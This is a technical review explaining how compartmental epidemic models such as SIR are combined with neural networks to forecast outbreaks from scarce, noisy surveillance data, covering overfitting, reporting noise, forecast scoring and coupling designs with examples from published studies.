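# Combining compartmental epidemic models with neural networks to forecast from little data

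## Epidemic models, neural forecasters and the shortage of data

Epidemic forecasting uses surveillance data to estimate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the coming weeks. The compartmental model, a long-established tool, divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and uses a small set of equations to describe how people move between them. The neural network, a newer tool, is a flexible function with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to past data. A hybrid forecaster combines the two. Researchers build hybrids chiefly because outbreaks produce little data, which gives a network on its own few examples to learn from, and a compartmental model on its own is often too rigid to follow real case counts.

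During the influenza season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from outside teams and combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) drew on 46 forecasts from 36 groups and predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions nationally for the week ending 28 November, a fourfold range less than three weeks ahead. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends. Teams in this programme forecast the current week and the next three, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Other studies use horizons of one to four weeks.

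The data record behind such a forecast is often just as short. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated outbreaks of 24 and 34 weekly counts and about 22 weeks of deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave. Early in a wave, a forecaster has only a fraction of that data.

### The compartmental model

Most compartmental models extend the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and N is the whole population:

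```
dS/dt = −β S I / N
dI/dt =  β S I / N − γ I
dR/dt =  γ I
```

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so that 1/γ is the average infectious period. The product S·I reflects an assumption that everyone mixes with everyone: twice as many infectious people, or twice as many susceptible ones, means twice as many new infections. Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, list the other assumptions, among them a closed population, no delay between catching the infection and passing it on, and lifelong immunity. (Some texts leave out the division by N, in which case β stands for a correspondingly smaller number.)

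The ratio R0 = β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Once some people are immune, this average falls to the effective reproduction number, R_t = R0 · S/N.

Rewriting the second equation as dI/dt = (β S/N − γ) I shows why an epidemic peaks. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, and if R0 is above 1 the number of infectious people grows by a roughly constant percentage each day. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so a growing share of contacts is with people who already have the disease or have recovered from it, and each case produces fewer new ones. The number of infectious people peaks when S/N has fallen to 1/R0, where R_t equals 1 and new infections only just replace recoveries, and then declines.

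Eshtewy and colleagues use β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day for illustration. With these values, the infectious period averages ten days and R0 is 3. Infections peak when a third of the population is still susceptible and about 30% is infectious. Those infectious people go on infecting others, so the epidemic overshoots, and about 94% of the population has had the disease by the end.

An epidemic wave can change direction for reasons other than a shrinking supply of susceptible people. People may avoid contact, schools may close for the holidays, or a new variant may spread more easily than the last. Modellers represent such changes by letting the transmission rate β(t) vary over time, so that R_t = β(t) S/(γN). A peak can then come from a fall in S or in β(t).

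Two extensions recur in forecasting. The SEIR model adds a compartment E for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on, and who become infectious at rate σ. The SIRS model lets immunity wane at rate ω, which returns recovered people to the susceptible group. The equations that change are:

```
SEIR:  dE/dt = β S I / N − σ E       dI/dt = σ E − γ I
SIRS:  dS/dt = −β S I / N + ω R      dR/dt = γ I − ω R
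```

The latent stage leaves R0 at β/γ but slows the growth of the epidemic, since each round of infection takes longer. For COVID-19, Rama and colleagues set the mean latent period at 3.7 days and the mean infectious period at 2.5 days. When immunity wanes, people become susceptible again, which makes further waves possible. *EINNs* (Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues, 2022), a hybrid forecaster for influenza and COVID-19, therefore uses SIRS for influenza. For COVID-19 it uses SEIR with time-varying rates and an added compartment for deaths. Of these five compartments, it treats only deaths as observed.

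### How a network learns to forecast

A neural forecaster starts without any such account of transmission. The developer cuts the historical series into pairs, each with an input window (say, six weekly counts) and a target (the four counts that follow). The network predicts the target from the input, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats many times. A common design is the recurrent network, which processes the weeks in order and carries a numerical summary of the past from one step to the next. Fong and Yeung (2023), in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*, combined a recurrent layer with a transformer, which let the model use data from other states when forecasting each one. The model took weekly and cumulative cases and deaths as inputs and produced 23 quantiles for each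 target, the values below which the true count should fall with probability 1%, 2.5%, 5% and so on up to 99%.

When a network has thousands of weights and only a few dozen counts to train on, training can push the loss very low by fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Errors on new data then grow, which is called overfitting. The usual safeguard is to hold some data back as a validation set and stop training once the error on that set starts to rise.

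During an outbreak, the most recent weeks make the best validation set because they most resemble the weeks to come, but Fong and Yeung point out that this arguably also makes them the most valuable weeks to train on. Picking validation weeks at random avoids this conflict, though it can include the early months of a pandemic, which may be a poor guide to what comes next. Fong and Yeung also found that networks with different random starting weights could perform very differently, so they averaged the forecasts of the best ten of fifteen networks to get a steadier result.

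Thirty weekly counts hold much less information than thirty independent measurements would. Cut into windows of six weeks of input and four weeks to forecast, they yield 21 training pairs, but neighbouring pairs share nine of their ten counts, and only three pairs fit side by side without overlap. The counts are also autocorrelated, meaning that each week's count is strongly related to the previous week's. A textbook approximation for the effective number of independent observations when estimating an average is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one value and the next. For n = 30 and ρ = 0.9, this is about 1.6. The formula does not apply directly to fitting a network, but it gives a rough idea of how little data there is for even a small recurrent network with 32 hidden units, which has more than 3,000 weights.

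A forecaster would probably most like a network to learn the turn from growth to decline, but a single-peaked wave contains only one example of it. A few more waves may add little. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 2024–25 was only the third full US influenza season with hospital admissions as the forecasting target. The first two seasons peaked in December, at fewer than 30,000 and fewer than 25,000 weekly admissions. The third had two peaks and reached its maximum, more than 50,000, in February. A network trained on the first two seasons would have had no similar example to learn from. Separate series for each state add examples, but fewer independent ones than there are states, because the states share much of the same weather, viral strains and holidays.

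### Surveillance noise

Reported counts also differ from the true epidemic, partly by chance. These differences are called surveillance noise. If independent events occur at an average of μ per week, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, which has variance μ. Real counts usually vary more than this, so modellers often use the negative binomial distribution, which has variance μ + μ²/r, where a smaller r means more noise. Rama and colleagues used r = 100 for their main simulated data. At an average of 10,000 infections a week, this gives a standard deviation of about 1,000, ten times that of a Poisson distribution.

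Counts also leave out many cases. The CDC estimated at least 32 million cases, 15 million medical visits and 390,000 hospital admissions for the 2025–26 influenza season, as summarized by IZ Summit Partners (2026). On those figures, fewer than half of the cases led to a visit, and about one in 82 led to an admission. Missing cases would do little harm if the counted fraction stayed constant, because the curve would keep its shape, but when that fraction changes, a rise in reporting looks just like a rise in infections. In the CDC round of November 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week in 30 of the 50 states. The agency's series also has a gap from late April to the end of October 2024, when hospitals were not required to report.

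Counts also arrive late, because people take time to develop symptoms and seek care, and hospitals and laboratories take time to report. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes surveillance signals as delayed proxies for transmission and links the delay to worse forecasts near turning points, when the data still show growth after transmission has begun to slow.

Agencies also revise their figures. New Zealand's health authorities repeatedly revised the COVID-19 admissions data, and *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that real-time estimates of expected admissions were higher than the end-of-season estimates in most rounds. The gap was widest near the peaks, where the real-time estimates suggested that the epidemic was still growing. The influenza data were far more stable.

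Data revisions also distort tests of forecasting models. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, studied US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25 and found that in 18% of state-weeks the latest count available to forecasters later changed by more than a quarter. Testing a model afterwards on the corrected figures gives it information that nobody had at the time. Bracher and Funk re-examined one such test, in which forecasting software written by an AI system had beaten the CDC ensemble by 11%. Where the last count had barely changed, the two performed equally well. Where it had changed by more than a quarter, the software led by 31%. They attribute virtually all of the gain to the leaked information. A revised version of the system ranked first in real time the following season, so their objection applies to the test rather than the method.

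Daily data also have a weekly cycle. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, compared COVID-19 reporting across 200 countries and found systematic under-reporting at weekends. UK deaths had a strong weekly cycle when counted by date of report but no detectable cycle when counted by date of death, so the cycle came from the reporting process. Adding daily counts into weekly totals removes most of the effect. Correcting daily figures with a fixed weekday pattern is riskier because the pattern changes over time. In the US data used in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, reporting typically peaked on Tuesdays in the summer surge, on Fridays in the winter surge and on Thursdays during the Delta wave.

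Random errors in the counts tend to cancel out over several weeks, but a delay or drift in reporting pushes many successive counts in the same direction, so smoothing will not remove it.

### Scores and the persistence baseline

Two scores are common for a single-number forecast, which is usually the median m of the predicted distribution. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |m − y| over all observations y. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (m − y)². Squaring gives large misses more weight, so errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 admissions have an MAE of 20 but an RMSE of about 26.

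Neither number means much without a comparison. The simplest is with the persistence baseline, which repeats the last observed value. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because most epidemic curves do not move far in one week. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's MAE by that of a naive forecast, usually a one-step persistence forecast on the training data. A value above 1 means that the model's errors are larger on average than the naive forecast's. Rama and colleagues similarly divide each of their error scores by the baseline's score over the same forecasts.

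The baseline can produce a range as well as a single value. Rama and colleagues pool all past week-to-week changes with the same changes reversed in sign, then draw from this pool at random to build 10,000 possible continuations of the series. The median stays near the last observed value and the spread widens with the horizon. CDC's influenza programme uses a similar baseline. In the three seasons that Frutos and colleagues examined, the programme's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many outside teams, had a national error score 30%, 26% and 44% lower than the baseline's.

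The score in that comparison is the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls the de facto standard for probabilistic epidemic forecasts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how it works. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the observation with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is the width plus a penalty for any miss, and the WIS is a weighted average over K such intervals and the median:

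```
IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y lies outside)
WIS  = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (α_k / 2) · IS_αk ] / (K + ½)
```

An 80% interval from 80 to 120 admissions scores 40 if the observation is 110. If the observation is 130, the score is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. Lower scores are better, so the score penalizes intervals that are too wide and, more heavily, narrow ones that miss. For a single-value forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error. The WIS is in the same units as the data, so large states and weeks with many admissions count for more in an average. Bracher and colleagues add that long horizons can also dominate the average, and advise looking at each horizon separately.

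Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a stated interval. If a model issues twenty forecasts with well-calibrated 90% intervals, about 18 observations should fall inside them. If only 11 do, coverage is 55% and the intervals are too narrow; if all 20 do, the intervals may be too wide. Twenty is a small sample, so even a perfectly calibrated model would capture anywhere from 16 to 20 observations about 96% of the time, and dependence between successive weeks widens that range further. Over the three influenza seasons in Frutos and colleagues, the ensemble's national 95% intervals contained 81%, 91% and 92% of the observations. Coverage is best read alongside the WIS, because a model can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals.

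### Ways to join the two models

A hybrid forecaster assumes that the epidemic follows a given compartmental model. This assumption, called a mechanistic prior, narrows the range of curves that the network can fit, which may lower forecast error when data are scarce. It also biases the forecast if the model's equations are wrong. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) stresses this danger for hybrid models in general.

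The terms series and parallel come from chemical process modelling. In *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) modelled a bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow on a feed of nutrients. They had equations for the balance of material entering and leaving the tank but no good equations for the reaction rates. They therefore connected two parts in series: a network estimated the rates, and the balance equations used them to calculate concentrations. The combination needed significantly fewer training examples than a network alone and extrapolated much more accurately. Two years later, Thompson and Kramer modelled penicillin fermentation using a rough equation for the reaction rates and, in parallel, a network that predicted a correction to it. *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (2023) recounts that the corrected rates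 then went into balance equations, which made the system partly parallel and partly serial.

In a series coupling, one model's output is the other model's input, and epidemic forecasters use both orders. The network can come first and supply a rate such as β(t), from which the compartmental equations compute the forecast. The forecast then always obeys the equations, however odd the network's β(t). A differential equation whose right-hand side is wholly or partly a network is called a neural ODE. In the opposite order, the compartmental model passes its fitted curve or estimated compartments to the network, which produces a forecast that need not obey the equations.

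A parallel coupling adds or averages the outputs of the two models. In one version, residual correction, the network predicts the error of the compartmental forecast. The compartmental model can forecast without the network, which only adjusts the result. Schweidtmann and colleagues expect such a correction to help mainly within the range of the training data, which is a serious limitation if the next wave is unlike the last.

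The equations can also be used only in training. An informed loss penalizes the network for violating the compartmental equations as well as for missing the data. In the basic form, the network takes time as input and outputs the compartment sizes, and the training procedure checks whether their rates of change match the equations at chosen times, called collocation points. A network trained this way is a physics-informed neural network (PINN). The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* cautions that such a network may stop satisfying the equations when it extrapolates.

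Finally, a developer can run the compartmental model many times with different parameters and train the network on the simulated epidemics. Fong and Yeung did this with an SIR-type model that included deaths and reinfection. They also used the simulated series for validation, so they could use the most recent weeks of real data for training. With this method, the equations affect the forecast only through the simulated data, and the trained network can run without them.

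## How an epidemic model limits overfitting and filters noise

An overfitted network's forecast depends heavily on the noise in the few counts it was trained on, so slightly different counts from the same outbreak might have produced a very different forecast. Building in a compartmental model reduces this dependence but can introduce bias. The bias-variance decomposition, a standard formula in statistics, describes this tradeoff.

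### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

Suppose that a future count is y = f + ε, where f is the value the epidemic would produce on average and ε is surveillance noise with mean zero and variance σ². Call the forecast f̂. Imagine rerunning the outbreak many times with the same f but fresh noise, and training the forecaster again each time. The expected squared error is then:

```
E[(y − f̂)²]  =  (E[f̂] − f)²  +  Var(f̂)  +  σ²
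                    bias²         variance    irreducible noise
```

Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true value. Variance is the scatter of the forecasts around their own average. The remaining forecast error comes from noise in the future count itself, which no forecaster can reduce. A network's random starting weights add to its variance, which is why Fong and Yeung averaged ten networks. Averaging removes much of this added variance, but when all the networks learn from the same noisy counts, the error due to that noise remains.

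A mechanistic prior lowers variance by shrinking the set of curves the forecaster can produce. A large network can pass a curve through almost any eight weekly counts. An SIR model with constant rates has only a few adjustable parameters: β, γ and the initial compartment sizes. No choice of these parameters produces a weekly zigzag, so a zigzag in the data has little effect on the forecast. But if no choice produces the real epidemic either, the forecast will have bias, an error that remains in even the best-fitting curve, however much data there is.

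*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (Koshizuka and Sato, 2025) made this argument precise for regression models that must satisfy a differential equation. For an ordinary regression with d weights and n observations, the worst-case error in the weights scales as √(d/n). With the equation imposed, the paper's bound scales as √(k·log(kd)/n), so the total number of weights matters only through a logarithm. Here k is the dimension of the set of weights that satisfy the equation, or roughly how many numbers it takes to pick out one solution.

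One test used a mass on a spring, whose motion depends on two numbers, its starting position and velocity. As weights were added, the error grew for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights but uses no equation. The error stayed stable for the model constrained by the spring's equation. In another test, the equation had one linear and one squared term, as in logistic growth, and the model had 200 weights. Imposing the equation cut the mean squared error on new data from 0.72 to 0.013.

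Koshizuka and Sato also tested a model that could not represent the true curve, by removing the spring's true frequency from the set of waves that the model could combine. With ten data points, the error was 1.435, of which 1.430 was bias. Increasing the number of weights from 17 to 33 barely changed the error, to 1.434. The equation was correct in this test, but a wrong equation causes a similar kind of error because it also rules out the true curve.

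A model with lower variance often fits the training data less well. In *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (2025), a study of COVID-19 in Italy, a network trained on real counts fitted the training period better than one trained on data generated by a compartmental model, but the network trained on generated data was more accurate on the test period.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and weight decay

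Under a hard constraint, every curve that the forecaster can produce solves the equations exactly. An informed loss imposes a soft constraint, which the curve can violate at a cost. Weight decay, the neural version of ridge regression, penalizes large weights. For an SIR model, the three training problems are:

```
hard:          minimize  data error,  with S and I solving the SIR equations
soft:          minimize  data error + λ · mean squared violation of the SIR equations
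weight decay:  minimize  data error + κ · sum of squared weights
```

The violation of the infectious equation at time t is dI/dt − βSI/N + γI, which is zero if the network's curve obeys the equation at that time. Setting λ to zero removes the constraint, and a very large λ makes it close to a hard constraint.

The penalty matters most where there are no data. *MP-PINN* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on the first 35 days of a COVID-19 wave in each Italian region and forecast the next 97 days. Its loss penalizes departures from the SIR equations on all 132 days. In the forecast period, there are no counts to fit, so the equations are the only part of the loss that constrains the curve.

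With enough collocation points, a soft constraint can work as well as a hard one. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear equations and kernel regression, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. Above a threshold number of points, the error falls with additional data as quickly as it would under an exact constraint. Below the threshold, the improvement depends on both the number of observations and the number of points. Adding collocation points takes only computing time, so an epidemic forecaster can use far more of them than weekly counts. However, the proof assumes that the equation is correct, and adding points does not fix errors in the equation.

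Some plausible constraints are too weak to help. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained neural ODEs on data for all three compartments from the first fifth of simulated SIR epidemics. They required the compartments to be non-negative and sum to the total population. The networks fitted the training period almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest of the epidemic. A vast number of curves meet both conditions, and few of them resemble an epidemic. By contrast, a network penalized for violating the SIR equations forecast simulated SIR epidemics accurately.

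Weight decay tends to make a network's output smoother, but it contains no information about epidemics, so it doesn't favor a curve that peaks as susceptible people run out over an equally smooth one that keeps rising. It can still be useful alongside a penalty for violating the epidemic equations. In *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both penalties in a network for California's COVID-19 data. The network forecast better with the epidemic equations than without them. When they removed weight decay and kept the equations, performance worsened by an average of 22% for cases, 9% for deaths and 43% for hospital admissions. One likely reason is that a network also supplied the transmission rate, β(t), which the equations do little to keep smooth.

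### A straight line against a quadratic

A small example shows how much error a wrong prior can add and still be worth using. Early in an SIR epidemic, I grows by a roughly constant percentage each day, so its logarithm follows a straight line with slope β − γ. Fitting a line to the log counts imposes this simple epidemic model. The example uses a quadratic, which can also bend, to represent a flexible learner, although a neural network is far more flexible.

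Take eight weekly counts whose natural logarithms carry independent noise with standard deviation 0.2, or roughly 20% of the count. The task is to forecast four weeks after the last count. Let u be the distance in weeks from the middle of the data, so that the eight counts run from u = −3.5 to u = 3.5 and the forecast is for u = 7.5. The variance of the predicted mean is:

```
line:       0.2² × [1/8 + u²/42]                      = 0.059   standard error 0.24
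quadratic:  0.2² × [1/8 + u²/42 + (u² − 5.25)²/168]   = 0.678   standard error 0.82
```

Over the eight weeks, u² sums to 42 and averages 5.25, and (u² − 5.25)² sums to 168. The value of u² − 5.25 is at most 7 within the data but 51 at the forecast week, so a small error in the estimated bend becomes a large error in the forecast. Standard errors of 0.24 and 0.82 log units correspond to factors of about 1.3 and 2.3 in the count.

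Now suppose that true growth does bend, and that the log curve contains a term c·u². The quadratic can represent the bend, so it has no bias. The line misses it, and its four-week forecast has a bias of 51c. Comparing the line's squared bias with the quadratic's extra variance gives the condition under which the line has the lower expected squared error:

```
(51c)² < 0.2² × 51²/168,   so   |c| < 0.2/√168 ≈ 0.015
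```

The 51 cancels, so the limit is the same at every forecast horizon. It is also surprisingly high. With c = 0.015, the weekly growth rate changes by 0.03 every week, and the line's four-week forecast is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. The quadratic's forecast is right on average but varies so much that its expected squared error is no lower than the line's.

Real epidemics can reach this limit early. In the SIR example with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, the log curve bends this sharply once about 0.7% of the population is infectious. The full SIR equations produce the bend automatically, but the modeller has to know what share of infections the counts represent in order to place it correctly.

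With sixteen weeks of data, the 168 becomes 5,712 and the limit on |c| falls to about 0.0026. The table gives the typical error of the four-week forecast when the true bend is c = 0.01, measured in log units as √(bias² + variance) and leaving out the irreducible noise.

| Weeks of data | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.32 |

More data makes the quadratic much better but the line worse. The line's slope is an average over the whole period, so after the curve has been bending for sixteen weeks, the slope is further from the current growth rate.

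The limit is also proportional to the noise. Rama and colleagues simulated epidemics with their main noise setting, r = 100, and with stronger noise, r = 50. For large counts, the log counts then have standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.14, which give eight-week limits of about 0.008 and 0.011. A wrong prior is therefore tolerable only while data are scarce or noisy.

Formal results for more general equations follow a similar pattern. In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) analyzed a case where the equation describes a flat curve. If the true curve is exactly flat, squared error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of observations, compared with n^(−2/3) for a method that assumes only smoothness. Eight times as much data then cuts the error by a factor of about eight instead of four. If the curve isn't flat, their bound has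 an extra term that is proportional to the error in the equation and shrinks only at the slower rate.

*Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (Doumèche, 2026) proves that when the error in the equation exceeds a threshold, no method, including PINNs, can use the equation to make its own error fall at a faster rate as data accumulate. Like the limit on c, the threshold generally shrinks with more data and rises with more noise. The theorem covers equations in two or more dimensions, such as time and space, so it applies to an SIR model only by analogy. Even above the threshold, the theorem allows the equation to reduce the method's error by a constant factor, which could be valuable with thirty weekly counts.

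Experiments outside epidemiology support this. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) used data from seven runs of a tank that crystallizes citric acid. The study corrected physical equations with either a linear term or a small neural network, then predicted each run from a model trained on the other six. The neural corrections had lower training error, but the linear ones predicted the held-out runs better. *System Identification Through Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used a penalty that discouraged steep changes in a network's output and contained no equations. On simulated predator and prey populations, the best penalty strength rose from 0.001 with no noise to 0.005 with 1% noise and 0.01 with 2%.

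Su and colleagues built a hybrid forecaster called EpiNode, in which neural ODEs set the rates of an SIRS model. They tested it on data simulated with a different model, which included a latent stage that SIRS leaves out. EpiNode had an RMSE of 0.0041, compared with 0.0307 for a neural ODE without epidemic equations, so a forecaster can do well even when its epidemic model is wrong. But another network, with the same SIRS equations in its loss, had an RMSE of 0.0295, barely better than the neural ODE. Much of EpiNode's advantage must therefore come from the rest of its design, including its flexible rates, which can partly make up for the missing stage.

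Qian and colleagues trained their network with equations on 4 to 24 weeks of data. Even with the equations, 4 or 8 weeks was too short, and forecasts were worse than with longer training data. Forecasts based on 12 or 16 weeks were about as accurate as those based on the full history, and going to 20 or 24 weeks added little. They didn't test a network without the equations this way, so we can't tell from this test whether the benefit of the equations shrinks as data accumulate.

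### Which noise the equations remove

Least-squares fitting chooses the allowed curve closest to the data. Eight weekly counts form one point in an eight-dimensional space, with one axis per week. If the allowed curves are straight lines, they form a two-dimensional plane in that space. The fit moves the data point to the nearest point on the plane, an operation called projection. This removes the part of the noise at right angles to the plane, but the part along the plane stays in the fitted curve and affects the forecast.

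Independent noise has, on average, the same variance in each of the eight directions. The plane covers two of them, so the fit retains a quarter of the noise variance. A quadratic fit retains three-eighths, and a network that passes through every point retains all of it. The curves of an SIR model form a bent surface instead of a plane, but the same reasoning holds approximately near the best fit, with one dimension for each parameter estimated from the data.

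Reporting errors that follow a pattern can behave very differently. For each distortion, the table gives the share of its sum of squares in the log counts that remains in a line fitted to eight weeks of data.

| Distortion | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Over-reporting and under-reporting in alternate weeks | 5% |
| Independent weekly scatter | 25% on average |
| A lasting jump in reporting after week 4 | 88% |
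| Reporting that grows by a fixed percentage each week | 100% |

Suppose that after week 4, wider testing doubles the share of infections that are reported, and the share stays at that level. The fitted line becomes steeper, and its four-week forecast is about 90% too high even without random noise. An SIR fit would match the steeper rise by raising the transmission rate.

Letting β vary over time weakens the filter further. Rearranging the second SIR equation gives β(t) = (N/S)·(γ + (dI/dt)/I), so some β(t) can reproduce almost any smooth infection curve that doesn't fall faster than people recover or require more infections than there are susceptible people. Any filtering then comes mainly from limits on how far and how fast β(t) can change.

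Qian and colleagues faced a slow distortion of this kind in California's COVID-19 admissions, which appeared to rise at first partly because more hospitals were joining the reporting system. They therefore discarded the first 20 weeks of admissions data. Their compartmental model also assumes that half of all infections are reported as cases throughout. If testing changed, the model would have to account for the change elsewhere, most likely in the transmission rate.

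EpiNode splits the infection series into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a fast residual before the data reach the epidemic equations. Beyond the last observation, it holds the residual at its past average and extends the trend in a straight line. Brief reporting errors mostly end up in the residual, so they have little effect on the forecast. A gradual expansion of testing would end up in the trend, and EpiNode would project it forward as if infections were rising.

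Many simulated tests leave this problem out. Rama and colleagues, for example, draw the noise independently for each week, so their simulations can show how well a method handles scatter but not how well it handles a drift in reporting. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) instead added noise to the simulated SIR curves used for training. For four-week forecasts of the 2023–24 season, this reduced the WIS slightly, from 1.63 to 1.56, and raised the coverage of the 90% intervals from 39% to 45%, so more than half of the observations still fell outside them. A prior that is too narrow can cause such low coverage, because the curves it allows may be close to one another and still all miss the real epidemic.

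## Passing an epidemic model's output to a network

The simplest hybrid forecasters leave the compartmental model unchanged. A developer fits the model to the counts, usually by least squares, and then passes its output to a network. The network either uses this output to make its own forecast (series coupling) or predicts the compartmental forecast's error (residual correction). Both designs work with any existing epidemic model, even a large simulation that would be hard to build into a network.

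When the network learns little from its few examples, residual correction can fall back on the compartmental forecast, but a series coupling cannot, because training may leave the network making almost no use of the epidemic model.

### Epidemic-model outputs as inputs

To train the network in a series coupling, the developer needs to know what the compartmental model would have produced at each past forecast date:

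```
for each past week t:
    fit the compartmental model, using only the counts up to week t
    inputs:  recent counts, plus outputs of the fit
             (R_t, S, I, or the model's forecast for weeks t+1 to t+4)
    target:  the counts for weeks t+1 to t+4
train the network on all of these pairs
today:  refit the model to all the counts and run the network on the new outputs
```

If there are thirty weekly counts and the first fit needs at least eight, weeks 8 to 26 can serve as forecast dates. The developer then runs 19 fits and gets 19 training pairs.

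Fitting the model once to the whole series is quicker than refitting it each week, but it makes the network's inputs for week t depend on later counts. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to log counts with 20% noise, a line fitted to the first four weekly counts forecasts week 8 with a standard error of 0.50 log units. A line fitted to all eight counts estimates week 8 with a standard error of 0.13. A network trained on inputs this accurate would learn to rely on them, but in real use its inputs would have about four times the error.

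Many of these outputs contain no new data. In an SIR model, the number of infectious people grows at the rate g = γ(R_t − 1), so R_t = 1 + g/γ. An R_t estimated from the last two weeks of counts is therefore their growth rate on a different scale. Giving the network R_t may still help, because a network with 19 examples may not learn to calculate a steady growth rate from noisy counts.

Errors in the fit also pass directly into the network's inputs. Suppose γ is 0.1 per day and expanded testing makes the share of infections reported grow by 3% a day. Counts then grow about 3 percentage points a day faster than infections, which adds about 0.3 to the estimated R_t. A shrinking epidemic with a true R_t of 0.9 would appear to be growing, with an estimate of about 1.2. The network could learn to correct this only if its training data included similar expansions in testing and some input that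 distinguished them from real growth.

A larger epidemic model can add information if it draws on other data. The Global Epidemic and Mobility model (GLEAM) divides the world into more than 3,000 subpopulations, runs a compartmental model in each, and uses flight and commuting data to move people between them. *A machine learning methodology for real-time forecasting of the 2019-2020 COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) used GLEAM's estimates as predictors, along with internet searches and news alerts. Its forecasting models were linear, so the coefficient on each predictor showed how much it contributed to the forecast, whereas the weights of a neural network are much harder to interpret.

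*National Holidays and Social Mobility Behaviors* (Aragão, dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses a network to forecast daily COVID-19 deaths in Brazil 14 days ahead. The researchers used a SEIRD model, which adds a compartment for deaths to SEIR, and let exposed people infect others. They fitted it to 14-day windows, moving forward one day at a time, and calculated R0 for each. They then trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it carries forward from one step to the next.

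Aragão and colleagues compared twelve sets of inputs, training the network 50 times on each. The table shows the median RMSE for seven of them over the last 28 days of data. For scale, Brazil was averaging about 3,070 deaths a day in mid-April 2021.

| Inputs | RMSE, deaths per day |
|---|---|
| Cases | 214.6 |
| Cases and holidays | 183.1 |
| Cases and R0 | 173.8 |
| R0 | 219.1 |
| R0 and holidays | 216.1 |
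| Mobility | 189.1 |
| Mobility and R0 | 199.5 |

Adding R0 to the case counts cut the error by 19%. A marker for holidays and the two weeks after them, which needs no epidemic model, cut it by 15%. Adding R0 to summaries of Google's data on people's movements raised the error by about 6%.

The evidence that R0 helps is weak. The 28 test days cover only two non-overlapping 14-day forecasts, and Aragão and colleagues used the same days to pick the best of the twelve input sets, so some of the best set's lead is probably due to luck.

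Barman, Panja and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemic-guided deep learning for spatiotemporal forecasting of Tuberculosis outbreak*, had much more data: 18 years of monthly tuberculosis cases from Japan's 47 prefectures. Their SIR model lets infection spread between neighbouring prefectures and slows the rise in new infections when many people are infectious. They tested four network designs with both series coupling and residual correction. (Their labels are the reverse of the usual ones: they call the series coupling "parallel" and residual correction "series".)

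In the series coupling, each network received recent case counts and the SIR model's infection curve up to the forecast date. The table gives the MAE of the 12-month forecasts, in cases per month, averaged over the prefectures. The SIR model alone had an MAE of 8.92.

| Network | Alone | SIR curve as input | Correcting the SIR forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.72 | 17.68 | 5.51 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 6.99 | 5.92 | 5.15 |
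| N-BEATS | 5.30 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| N-HiTS | 5.12 | 5.03 | 5.16 |

Adding the SIR curve as an input helped the temporal convolutional network considerably and the two best networks only slightly. It barely helped the transformer, whose error remained about twice that of the SIR model. In a series coupling, the loss measures only how well the network predicts the counts, so training can give the SIR input almost no weight. Even a network that uses the SIR curve can forecast more infections than there are susceptible people.

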